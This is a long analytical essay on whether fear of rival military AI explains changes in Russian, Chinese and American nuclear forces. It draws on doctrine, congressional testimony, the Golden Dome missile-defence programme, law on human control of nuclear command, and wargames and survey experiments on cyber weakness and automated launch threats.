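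They also expect AI to help the defender. Russia could use it to plan patrol routes for mobile launchers, notice preparations for an attack, and make sure launch orders arrive "under any strategic conditions". In his own article, Stefanovich also expects AI to improve Russia's ability to counter enemy reconnaissance. These are academics' views, and they may be as poor a guide to the leadership's plans as Chinese articles were before outsiders discovered China's silos. Even these academics treat AI as one concern among several.

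Russia also has better evidence than China about some military AI. Romashkina and Stefanovich say Ukraine is using small flight computers that guide drones after they lose their radio link, and Project Maven, American software that picks out targets in drone video. Russian officers can see how well these work against trucks and air defences, but they cannot tell how well secret American software would work against a missile launcher in a Siberian forest.

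### Drones against bombers and radars

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones. Kristensen and colleagues count seven Tu-95 bombers destroyed, which left Russia with about 45. The loss made little difference to Russia's ability to retaliate, because bombers account for only about 11 percent of its deployed strategic warheads.

The attack did change where Russia keeps its bombers. Most of the Tu-95s are now at Ukrainka, an air base in Russia's far east, and the faster Tu-160s are scattered among several bases. Russia had already moved most bombers away from Engels, a base nearer Ukraine, after attacks that began in 2022. Work on a nuclear storage bunker at Engels has stalled. Russia has also reportedly put up anti-drone nets at a submarine base in Kamchatka. All these measures respond to weapons Russia has seen in use, and none speeds up a nuclear launch.

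In May 2024 Ukrainian drones also damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. Losing a radar could matter more than losing several bombers, because a gap in coverage leaves leaders less time to react and less reason to trust other sensors. Russia's satellites have not always been able to fill such gaps. Ryabikhin cites a report that by the end of 2014 one of the three remaining Soviet-era satellites had malfunctioned and the other two provided coverage for only a few hours a day. Russia has since launched replacements.

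The attack on the radar and the later attack on the bombers both arguably met the third condition in Russia's doctrine, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either. Its published conditions are therefore a better guide to what it wants enemies to fear than to what it will do.

In *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* (2025), a paper for the British think tank RUSI, Kaushal and Dolzikova argue that in a war with NATO, Russia might have to consider using nuclear weapons to protect the rest of its deterrent, rather than to frighten its opponents into giving way. They don't think this is inevitable, because it depends partly on whether European countries build enough missile defences and long-range conventional weapons. Ukraine already has a cruise missile, the Flamingo, with a range of 3,000 kilometres. Eliason and Lynch say in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control, and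 a New Paradigm* that it could have strategic effects if Ukraine can make enough of them. Better AI could make such weapons more dangerous to mobile launchers, but Russia would have reason to worry about them without it.

### Applying the tests

| Change in Russia's forces | When it began | Best-supported reason | What fear of American AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter and readiness to launch quickly | 1980s or earlier | Surprise nuclear attack | Doubts about warning data and command links |
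| Burevestnik and Poseidon | Announced in 2018 | Missile defence and prestige | Some, if AI improves interception |
| Sarmat | Due in 2018 | Age of the missile it replaces | Very little |
| Broader doctrine | November 2024 | War in Ukraine | Some, since it covers massed drones |
| Moving bombers | 2022 onwards | Ukrainian drone attacks | Some, if drones can find targets by themselves |
| New mobile missile | Planned by 2021 | Replacing current missiles, and surviving an attack | Possibly a lot |

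The mobile missile is the best candidate for a response to AI. In December 2022 Karakaev said it would be more mobile than Yars, Russia's current truck-mounted missile, and a year later he emphasised stealth. Stealth would help hide a launcher from satellites whose pictures AI can sort. But Russia has wanted to hide its launchers since Soviet times, and Karakaev did not mention the project in his annual interviews in 2024 or 2025. Russia doesn't seem to be in much of a hurry with its existing launchers either. Building work has slowed or stalled at some garrisons, and whole brigades are parked on temporary concrete.

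Fear of American missile defence passes the tests much better than fear of American AI. Russian leaders have complained about missile defence for decades, and Burevestnik and Poseidon are suited to evading it. Kristensen and colleagues say Moscow also wants parity with the United States, prestige, and a way to make up for weaker conventional forces. AI could become part of the complaint. In *Strategic Review 2025*, Alexander Ermakov expects the American Golden Dome programme to use AI widely to control interceptors and assign targets. Yet he thinks even China could overwhelm Golden Dome's space-based interceptors by firing many missiles at once.

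The end of New START in February 2026 gave Russia an easy way to act on any fear of losing its launchers. Mounting all 810 stored strategic warheads would raise its deployed total by 45 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russian officials instead said they would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. Outsiders can no longer use the treaty to check whether Russia is doing so, but a badly frightened government would have had little reason to make the offer.

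### How much room Russia has left

Russia's forces depend heavily on missiles launched from trucks. These carry about 558 warheads, or 63 percent of those on Russia's land-based missiles, if each missile is loaded as Kristensen and colleagues assume. If an attacker could find and destroy every truck, Russia would still have about 1,240 deployed warheads on submarines, in silos and at bomber bases, twice China's whole stockpile. Many of these would be vulnerable in a surprise attack, but Russia could launch its silo missiles before they were hit. Better tracking of trucks is therefore less alarming for Russia than for China.

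If Russia is already prepared to launch on warning, fear of AI cannot push it to adopt that posture, but it could still make leaders act on weaker evidence or make them more willing to switch on Perimeter early in a crisis. If Russia still waits for the first explosions before it launches, adopting launch on warning is the one large step it has left, and it could do so by changing an instruction that satellites cannot detect.

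Russia could also make more visible changes, such as keeping more trucks on patrol, loading its bombers, or taking some of its roughly 1,794 shorter-range warheads out of storage. In December 2024 Putin said that shorter-range nuclear forces should be on "constant alert", but Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign of warheads on their launchers in normal times.

#### Would weakness in AI favour automation?

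The leading AI developers are American and Chinese, and Russia is unlikely to match them soon. It might compensate by automating its nuclear forces with simple systems like Perimeter. Russia also has a tradition of distrusting human operators. Ryabikhin says the designers of its satellite warning system removed a channel that let operators judge the images, because they considered an algorithm written by experts more reliable than a tired or frightened officer. The system now sends warnings automatically, although an operator can report that one looks false.

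That decision long predates fear of American AI, and recent evidence suggests Russia is cautious about going further. *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West*, a paper by the analyst Samuel Bendett, finds that Russian military writers expect machines eventually to replace people in war but want humans firmly involved for now. Bendett told Fox News much the same about nuclear forces, and takes Perimeter's survival as a sign that Russia prefers semi-automatic systems to fully automatic ones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* concludes that Russia uses AI selectively, where it helps on the battlefield. The money and programmers Russia devotes to drones in Ukraine are also unavailable for nuclear command.

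Russia voted in December 2025 against a UN resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that include AI. The United States, Britain and France also voted against it, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, so the vote is weak evidence about Russia in particular. Stefanovich calls American pressure for such commitments cynical, because the United States is itself interested in using AI in its nuclear forces.

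Weakness in AI strengthens Russia's case for building exotic weapons. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Nuclear Doctrine and Strategic Stability* recommends answering new technologies asymmetrically instead of copying them, and Russia can build a torpedo that bypasses missile defences without writing better software than its rivals. But such weapons are slow to develop, and each solves only one problem. If AI made cyber attacks on Russia's command network much more effective, Burevestnik and Poseidon would not help, because their crews would also need launch orders.

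## Is fear of rival AI changing American forces?

American commanders and senators talk about rival AI more openly than Chinese or Russian leaders do. They mention it mainly when arguing for more AI in the American command network. When they ask for more bombers, submarines or warheads, they usually cite the number of Chinese and Russian weapons. But fear of AI could still affect American forces indirectly, because American programmes alarm China and Russia, and American officials then cite Chinese and Russian reactions as reasons to expand.

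### What has changed since 2023

In October 2023 the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan group that Congress set up, concluded unanimously that the United States was not ready to deter Russia and China at the same time. It recommended buying more bombers and submarines than planned, and preparing to load stored warheads onto missiles. It also wanted the Air Force to prepare to keep some future bombers on continuous alert, and to study putting some future land-based missiles on trucks. American bombers remain off continuous alert, as they have been since 1991, and the Air Force is still designing Sentinel, its next land-based missile, for silos.

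In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Admiral Richard Correll, who took over Strategic Command in 2025, agreed with the commission's advice on nuclear forces. He also opposed lowering the alert level of silo missiles. In March 2026 he told senators that he needed 145 of the new B-21 bombers (the current plan is for at least 100), according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026). Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that he was also open to a larger fleet of missile submarines.

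New START, which had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026. The two countries had used the only extension the treaty allowed in 2021, so keeping its limits would have taken a new agreement. The main obstacles to one, according to Perry World House, were the war in Ukraine and American doubts about whether the arsenal was large enough given China's build-up. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, called the treaty "outdated" and praised President Trump for letting it lapse. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, wants a successor treaty.

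Congress has since made it easier to deploy more warheads. Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that Congress has paid for the Navy to reopen missile tubes on its submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for extra warheads on its silo-based missiles. The Navy had closed four of the 24 tubes on each submarine to comply with New START. Refilling those tubes on all 14 submarines would add 56 missiles and, at the current number of warheads per missile, about 250 warheads, or 14 percent of the warheads the United States now deploys. As of August 2026, officials had not said whether they would deploy a larger force.

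By early October, the Trump administration had not published a Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which earlier administrations set out their nuclear policy. Instead, the Pentagon announced a Nuclear Strategy Review in March, which was still under way on 2 October according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, previewed the review with Correll in August. Colby wanted "rationally employable, limited options" for regional wars, which probably means more types of short-range, low-yield weapons. Klippenstein's *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026) quotes similar testimony that Colby gave the Senate in September.

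The review may also give less weight to damage limitation, the aim of destroying or intercepting enough of an enemy's nuclear weapons to blunt its retaliation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) argues that this change could remove the main justification for a larger long-range force. Colby came close to accepting that China can always retaliate when he said that nobody could "absolutely dominate" with nuclear weapons on both sides. Some Republicans in Congress want the opposite, so the review may not settle the matter.

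### The reasons officials give

At the March 2026 hearing, Wicker said that Russia had ten times as many tactical nuclear weapons as the United States and that China's arsenal would probably overtake the American one by the early 2030s. Reed said China could reach rough parity by 2030. Both predictions about China were more alarming than the Pentagon's forecast that it would have just over 1,000 warheads in 2030. The American military stockpile is about 3,700.

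Even the lower forecast gives planners a reason to ask for more warheads if they want to be able to destroy China's forces. At two warheads per silo, China's new silos alone would take 640, regardless of how good China's AI was.

Officials also cite the strength of rivals' conventional forces, though less often. The 2023 commission warned that if the United States and its allies could not field enough conventional forces for Europe and Asia at once, American strategy would have to rely more on nuclear weapons. Colby's limited options fit that argument because they are for regional wars that the United States might be losing. But his colleagues tend to justify such weapons by pointing to similar ones in Russia and China. Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, called the Russian and Chinese weapons "the most destabilizing nuclear weapons".

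AI comes up mostly in speeches about technology. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said that America's adversaries were making progress in AI but that the United States was ahead. "We simply must maintain and expand that lead," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024). The 2023 commission also recommended staying at the forefront of technologies such as AI, partly to avoid being surprised. Neither Cotton nor the commission cited rival AI as a reason for a higher alert level or more warheads.

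At the March 2026 hearing, Correll named the five threats that were changing fastest: cyber attack, weapons against satellites, interference with radio signals, new kinds of missile, and weak supply chains. He told senators that he had put cyber attack first on purpose. AI was not on the list, although it could make cyber attacks more dangerous. Breaking Defense's *'No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,' STRATCOM chief says* (2026) describes a speech in which he did mention AI, grouping it with the internet and social media as something that spreads the effects of a war beyond the battlefield.

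### The December 2026 warnings

Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, gave the most direct American warning about Chinese military AI at a defence forum in early December 2026. He said that China had built its own version of the Joint Fires Network, an American project that links sensors to weapons across the Pacific, and was adding AI to its version "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined".

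Trevithick (2026), in *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*, describes a network that would combine data from satellites, aircraft and ships, use AI to pick out likely targets and suggest a weapon for each, and keep updating the target's position while a missile was in flight. The main targets discussed are American aircraft carriers and other warships thousands of miles from China.

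Such a network adds little to the danger to most American nuclear weapons. China already knows where the silos are, and sensors that track surface ships cannot detect a submarine deep underwater. Bombers and their refueling aircraft would be more exposed if they flew from Pacific bases, but the submarines at sea carry enough warheads to retaliate without them.

Nuclear posture could still change considerably if American leaders expected to lose their carriers and bases early in a war over Taiwan, because they might then want more of the limited nuclear options that Colby describes. Rounds credited mutually assured destruction with keeping the peace with China and wanted to preserve it, but he worried that AI in these networks meant war "could happen a lot more quickly".

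Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, spoke just before Rounds. He said he was surprised by the "brazenness" of a Chinese test of what the United States believes was an orbital interceptor for shooting down missiles. Enough such interceptors could weaken American nuclear retaliation. But his quoted remark was not about AI, and one test falls far short of a defence against the 700 to 900 warheads on American submarines at sea.

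Others on the panel drew a conclusion about trade. Horacio Rozanski, head of the defence contractor Booz Allen, said that anyone adding AI to a targeting network would want advanced Nvidia chips, some of which had reached China despite American export bans. Keeping those chips out of China would respond to Chinese AI without changing American nuclear posture. Rozanski has a commercial interest in the subject, since his company sells AI to the American government.

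### AI in the American command network

Within the American nuclear forces, fear of rival AI is easiest to find in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Pentagon is replacing most NC3 systems along with the missiles, submarines and bombers they serve. Strategic Command has built a model of threats to NC3 systems to help it decide what to buy, and Correll says cyber security has improved greatly over two years with money from Congress.

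In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman, who led planning for the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said that without AI "we're going to lose". His main argument was that future networks would carry more data than people could process in time. He did not say that a rival's AI would cause the loss.

The other uses that officers describe would also be worth having if no rival had AI:

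- **Planning.** Cotton wanted to be able to answer a president's request for options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.
- **Routing.** Neuman wanted software to choose the fastest and safest path for a launch order when an enemy might have compromised some of the links.
- **Maintenance.** A Space Force colonel suggested using past data to predict which equipment would fail.

Routing comes closest to being a response to a rival's AI, because a rival that used AI to improve its hacking could compromise more communication links. But the links would also need protection from ordinary hackers and jammers. Neither Cotton nor Neuman named a Chinese or Russian command system that the United States had to match, so rivalry seems to be an additional argument for something Strategic Command already wanted.

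Accounts differ on how far this has gone. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing" to put AI into their nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp found that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority. Both could be partly right. Generals have promoted AI for nuclear command since at least 2024, but Cotton admitted that his command still had "a long way to go" just to get its data in one place.

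Neuman wants AI to route messages because a human operator could not tell which links an enemy had compromised. He also wants a human to check the AI because the AI could not tell whether an enemy had corrupted its data. But an operator who cannot judge the links may not be able to judge the data either. Independent sensors would help more than an extra person looking at the same data.

#### What the law says about human control

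The main American law on the subject is Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 financial year. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the section sets a policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards. In particular, AI should not interfere with how weapons work, with checks that an order is genuine, or with the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

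Congress wrote this as a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban with penalties. Encode, a campaign group that helped to draft the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the military may still use AI in early warning and strategic communications. One AI system could therefore warn the president that an attack was under way, and another could list possible responses, as long as the president chose one and people carried it out.

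A Senate bill would go further. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* describes a section that would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would also urge it to adopt AI "aggressively" to stay ahead militarily. Even this ban would not cover the use of AI in the warnings and advice that reach the president before a launch.

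Officers have promised more than the law requires. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, then the Air Force's senior officer for nuclear matters, said that the decision to use nuclear weapons would always belong to a human, the president. A later administration could change that policy, but if Congress banned AI from making the decision, the administration could not lawfully ignore the ban. Nuclear-armed states have never agreed on what keeping a "human in the loop" means, so a foreign government can't easily check whether the United States is doing it.

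### Would American forces look different without rival AI?

Most of the new weapons were planned too early for fear of rival AI to explain them. Senator Deb Fischer told the March hearing that the United States had settled its present force structure 16 years earlier, long before anyone worried much about Chinese AI. Sentinel, the B-21 and the next missile submarine replace old equipment. The push for AI in NC3 began during the recent AI boom, but that was also when the software became good enough to be useful.

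The reasons American officials give for wanting more warheads also suggest that fear of rival AI isn't the motive. Officials who fear rival AI say so in public, so their use of other arguments for more warheads is stronger evidence than similar silence in Beijing would be. It isn't conclusive, because some of the testimony is secret, and a senator can explain a missile count to voters more easily than a software problem.

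Fear of AI is a poor explanation for the commission's proposal to put missiles on trucks. The proposal would move missiles out of silos, where they don't rely on hiding, and onto roads, where better tracking software would threaten them most. It makes more sense as a response to a large Chinese and Russian force that could aim several warheads at every silo. Continuous bomber alert protects against any surprise attack, and short-range nuclear weapons don't protect anything from AI.

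A better example is the NSA's call in December 2026 for sensitive military networks to change their encryption faster. The call followed discoveries by AI companies that a rival might also make, but the NSA did not give Chinese or Russian AI as the reason. Some of these networks may carry nuclear orders. If they do, this is the clearest case of AI changing the American nuclear command system, and the faster encryption change makes that system safer.

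Domestic politics alone can explain some of the rest. Every year since the 2017 defence act, Congress has barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 land-based missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reports that the 2026 act made this minimum permanent. The paper calls the figure arbitrary and attributes it to members of Congress who favour these missiles. The law would keep the 400 missiles in place even if fear of rival AI disappeared or AI made their silos much easier to destroy.

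Fear of rival AI therefore explains little about the size and readiness of American forces, though it probably explains a small part of the interest in AI for NC3. That could change if American leaders came to believe a rival could find their submarines, because the United States relies on them heavily.

### Golden Dome and the cycle of reactions

In January 2025, Trump ordered the missile defence programme now called Golden Dome. Its layers, including interceptors in orbit, are meant to protect the country from ballistic missiles, hypersonic weapons and other attacks from the air. Under the order, the shield should also guarantee "a second-strike capability", so protecting American nuclear forces is part of its official purpose.

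Even a weak defence would help with that. In the earlier example, about 16 missiles survive an attack that aims two warheads at each of 400 silos. If interceptors stopped one in ten of the incoming warheads, about 31 missiles would survive. But the same interceptors could also shoot at Chinese missiles launched in retaliation for an American first strike. China's planners have to allow for that use, regardless of the purpose stated in the order.

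The programme is part of a much older cycle. The table shows which links in that cycle have good public evidence and which remain guesses.

| Link in the cycle | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American missile defences lead Russia to build weapons that avoid them | Putin gave this reason for Burevestnik and Poseidon in 2018 | Documented |
| Such weapons help to justify Golden Dome | Correll and Wicker both cited new Russian and Chinese missiles when discussing American defences | Documented |
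| Golden Dome alarms China and Russia | The two governments called it destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025 | Documented |
| The alarm changes their forces | China tested an apparent orbital interceptor, disclosed in late 2026 | Inferred |
| Those changes lead to larger American forces | Paparo expressed alarm at the test; no decision on forces has followed from it | Alarm documented, effect not yet seen |

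In his written answers, Correll said that Russia and China were building "novel weapons meant to defeat U.S. missile defense systems", and that Golden Dome had to cope with increasingly complex missiles. He was asking for a better defence against weapons that Russia had built in response to an earlier one. Wicker argued similarly at the hearing, listing Russia's nuclear torpedo and a Chinese missile that can release warheads from orbit before calling Golden Dome "long-overdue".

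The fourth link is weaker than it looks, because the United States learned of China's orbital test less than two years after Trump's order, which is very fast for a weapon begun in response to it. Chinese engineers have worked on related technology since at least 2007, when China destroyed one of its own satellites. China may also want orbital interceptors for its own missile defence, or to attack American satellites, including those of Golden Dome. A record showing that China decided to start or speed up the project after January 2025 would be much better evidence.

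China and Russia also have cheaper ways to answer Golden Dome, such as decoys and extra warheads, which outsiders might not see. An American planner who expects these countermeasures may ask for more interceptors before any countermeasures appear. The cycle can therefore continue even when one side is only guessing at the other's response, much as American planners in the 1960s prepared for Soviet multiple warheads without any evidence of them.

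#### How damage limitation speeds up the cycle

Missile defence encourages an arms race most when the country building it also targets its rival's silos. Suppose China wants 30 missiles, with one warhead each, to get through after an American first strike. If the United States aims two warheads at every silo, one silo in 25 survives, as in the earlier examples. China then needs 750 loaded silos, and the United States needs 1,500 warheads to attack them.

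A defence that stopped half the surviving missiles would double both figures, to 1,500 silos and 3,000 warheads. But if the United States stopped targeting the silos, China would need only 60 missiles to get 30 through the same defence. The numbers are invented, and no planned defence is likely to stop half of a large attack, but the example shows why Colby's review could matter more to China's build-up than the number of interceptors in Golden Dome. For that to happen, China would have to believe the change was real without being able to read American war plans, whereas it can count interceptors.

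#### Where AI comes in

AI has been a small part of the public debate about Golden Dome so far. If AI helps control the interceptors, as Ermakov expects, China and Russia will find it harder to judge how well the system works.

American officials see an advantage in that uncertainty. Cotton said that a lead in information technology would "create uncertainty in the calculus of our adversaries" and so strengthen deterrence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025) also quotes him as saying that superior AI would help combine conventional and nuclear forces. A Chinese officer who already worries about AI-guided conventional missiles would find that combination especially alarming.

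For AI to drive a cycle, China would also have to change its nuclear forces because of this fear, and American officials would then have to cite that change. There is no public case of that yet. The Chinese network that worried Rounds mainly threatens conventional forces, and he described it as a copy of an American one.

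## What do wargames and survey experiments show?

Historical records seldom show what leaders would have done under a different threat. In an experiment, researchers can tell some people that a rival can disable their nuclear weapons, tell others that the weapons are safe, and compare how they behave. No published experiment of this kind appears to use AI as the threat. The closest one used a cyber weapon. Some teams that had the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, but none of the teams that faced one without having their own did.

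### A secret weapon against the rival's command network

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country whose neighbour was equally strong and also had nuclear weapons. In the first of two scenarios, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a disputed region and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

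The researchers randomly gave teams different briefings about the two countries' NC3. Some teams had a secret cyber weapon with a high chance of stopping the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had the same kind of weapon against them, and that there was no clear way to fix the weakness. Some had both the weapon and the weakness, and the rest had neither.

| | Weapon only | Weapon and weakness | Weakness only | Neither |
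|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised nuclear alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the cyber weapon, second scenario | 82% | 92% | Had none | Had none |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Assuming the four groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams used them in the second, and all nine had the cyber weapon. Chance alone would produce such a split less than once in 500 tries. But the gap between 21 and 11 percent is only about three teams and could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in alert level in the first scenario.

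The game was also too small for its zeros to rule out a 5 percent chance of nuclear war in a crisis, which would be alarming. If 5 percent of teams with only a weakness would really use nuclear weapons in such a crisis, a group of 28 teams would still show no nuclear use about a quarter of the time.

Among players whose teams had only a weakness, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some held back because they doubted that their weapons would work. That reason applies to cyber attack on NC3 but not to AI that tracks launchers. A state whose launchers have been found can still fire them until the attack arrives, so it has a reason to fire early that these teams lacked.

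The cyber weapon in the game was also unrealistically powerful. Schneider and colleagues say such a weapon is unlikely to exist unless the target's network is highly centralised and has few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later paper, argues that highly centralised networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, so the design of a state's NC3 may matter as much as the skill of its rival's hackers.

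#### Confidence in an untested weapon

This game gives little support to Horowitz's argument that an attacker would hesitate to rely on an untested system. The briefings were equally vague about how long the weapon and the weakness would last, but players tended to trust their own weapon and play down their own weakness. Just over 30 percent of the teams without a cyber weapon still planned to attack the neighbour's NC3 in the second scenario.

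In that scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. All but four of these plans included a cyber attack on NC3, and 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Many players thought a cyber attack was less likely to escalate the crisis because it was covert. But a government that discovered one during an invasion might well conclude that a disarming strike had begun.

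Having a weakness of their own made teams more cautious at first. In the first scenario, 45 percent of teams with only the weapon used it, about twice the share among teams that also had a weakness. By the second scenario, this caution had disappeared. One team with both the weapon and the weakness wrote that it had to assume its own NC3 was compromised, so it would attack the neighbour's to buy time.

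Teams with only a weakness were also the least likely to raise their nuclear alert level in the second scenario, while almost 90 percent of teams with the cyber weapon did so. Schneider and colleagues think these teams were probably preparing for retaliation against their own attacks. If so, they raised their alert level more out of boldness than fear.

#### Giving up control

Fear did seem to make teams more willing to delegate. Schneider and colleagues report that many teams responded to a weakness in their NC3 by giving launch authority to lower commanders or to an automatic system. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell the neighbour so. Under that order, a successful hack alone could have set off a nuclear war. Another team planned to announce that every nuclear site, including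 submarines, could launch on its own if the country came under nuclear attack or lost the war.

The evidence for this comes from the teams' written plans. Schneider and colleagues quote several, but they don't compare how often each of the four groups delegated, although they do compare the groups on alert and nuclear use. This result links fear to a change of posture most directly, but it is also one of the least precisely measured.

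### Threats that a computer would carry out

A government may also want to automate its nuclear forces to make its threats more believable. A leader might be unwilling to start a nuclear war, but a computer would follow its program. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) tested this idea on two samples of the British public (800 and about 1,060 people) and on 117 members of Parliament.

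Respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version people would carry out the threat, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. Members of the public read one version, and the MPs read both in random order.

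In the first public sample, respondents put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. For the second sample, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically clear effect on willingness to back down.

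The MPs' results were almost the reverse. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, yet their support for crossing the red line was nine points lower when the threat was automated. In a sample of 117, that is a shift of ten or eleven people. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

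Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that everyone first read a vaguer warning in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons, before seeing either version of the threat. After that warning, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34 percent. So an explicit threat raised their estimate by four or five points, and automating it added almost nothing.

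The experiment measures how people react to an automated threat, not whether a frightened government would automate. It shows that automation might bring a benefit, which Schwartz and Horowitz call "meaningful but modest" in their August 2026 article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They expect most leaders to reject automation because it could malfunction or be hacked, though a leader already losing a war may be more tempted.

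A real government would also struggle to prove that its system was on, because it would not want to show anyone the software and could gain by bluffing. In the scenario, intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, so the respondents had no such doubts. The measured effects are therefore probably larger than those a real announcement would produce.

Fear of accidents may not discourage leaders from automation as much as one might hope. The public thought an accidental Russian launch was 13 points more likely under automation, but the MPs saw no clear difference. The MPs were judging a Russian system, though, and might be stricter about a British one.

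### Does a rival's AI change how people behave?

One set of games did vary what players knew about a rival's AI. For CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers ran crisis games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far a nuclear-armed rival had built AI into its military and government. The other group did not know the rival's AI capabilities.

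In the first round, players chose three responses from a list of 24, and the two groups' strategies did not differ by a statistically significant amount. But with about 15 players in each group, even a real difference of 30 percentage points in how many players chose a given response would usually go undetected. In discussion, the group that didn't know about the rival's AI wanted more diplomatic contact and clearer information about what each side had. CSIS concluded that gaps in knowledge about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely only once fighting has begun.

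Both countries in these games had a second-strike capability, and nothing in the first round threatened it. The result is therefore mild evidence that people don't panic simply because a rival has AI. We can infer little from it about how they would react to AI that could find their missiles.

Experts are more worried. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people based in the United States, 42 of whom answered the section on nuclear weapons. Of those 42, 76 percent expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, and 72 percent were at least moderately concerned about an arms race over AI in NC3. In written answers, some feared that a weaker state would build an AI-enabled dead hand and that it would malfunction.

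That fear matches Horowitz's theory about which states will automate, but it isn't independent evidence for the theory, since the experts may have read the same literature. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and say their sample probably includes too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. The survey also asked what respondents expected, which may be a poor guide to what they would do in a crisis.

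### What carries over to real governments

These experiments are most useful for judging behaviour in a crisis. The wargame lasted about three hours, so it could test decisions to raise alert levels or delegate authority, but not a decision to spend ten years building silos. Players made one set of choices in each scenario and no opponent responded, so the game couldn't show whether each side's precautions would frighten the other into taking more, as in Schelling's account of reciprocal fear.

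The hypothetical stakes could bias the results either way. Players may be more willing to use nuclear weapons because nobody will die, or more willing to hold back because they have no real country to lose. Group decisions probably encouraged restraint. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons, whereas an American president's advisers cannot overrule a launch order.

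Few of the players resembled the people who would make these decisions. More than half were senior professionals, but only 16 percent said they had nuclear expertise. About 71 percent were American, and the rest came from more than 30 countries, including India and Pakistan but not China or Russia. This matters because, as a War on the Rocks article points out, players bring their own institutional knowledge and risk attitudes to a game. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which draws on survey experiments begun in 2019, likewise finds that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war and that their choices depend heavily on the context and the person.

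The scenario also makes the two countries equally strong, which fits China poorly because it has far fewer warheads than the United States. A Chinese official might respond to a weakness more urgently than an American player who imagines a balanced contest. He might also be less willing to delegate, because the Communist Party controls nuclear weapons so closely.

If researchers repeated the game with Chinese or Russian officials, the most important result for the argument would be whether teams with only a weakness still showed restraint. If Chinese officials learned that American AI could find their launchers but kept their alert level low and did not fire first, fear of AI would seem to add little danger in a crisis. Its main effects would then come from delegation and from slower changes such as building more weapons. If they mounted warheads or fired early instead, the existing results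 would have understated the danger in China, where this fear is best documented.

Such a study would be hard to run. To reliably detect a rise from 28 to 50 percent in the share of teams that raise their alert level, researchers would need two groups of about 75 five-person teams, or about 750 officials in all. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* urges governments to fund more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear crises, but money alone would not persuade Beijing or Moscow to take part. Questioning officials one at a time would require only about 150 people. But Chinese officials might just repeat their government's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, so their answers about alert levels and delegation would probably be more informative than their answers about nuclear use.

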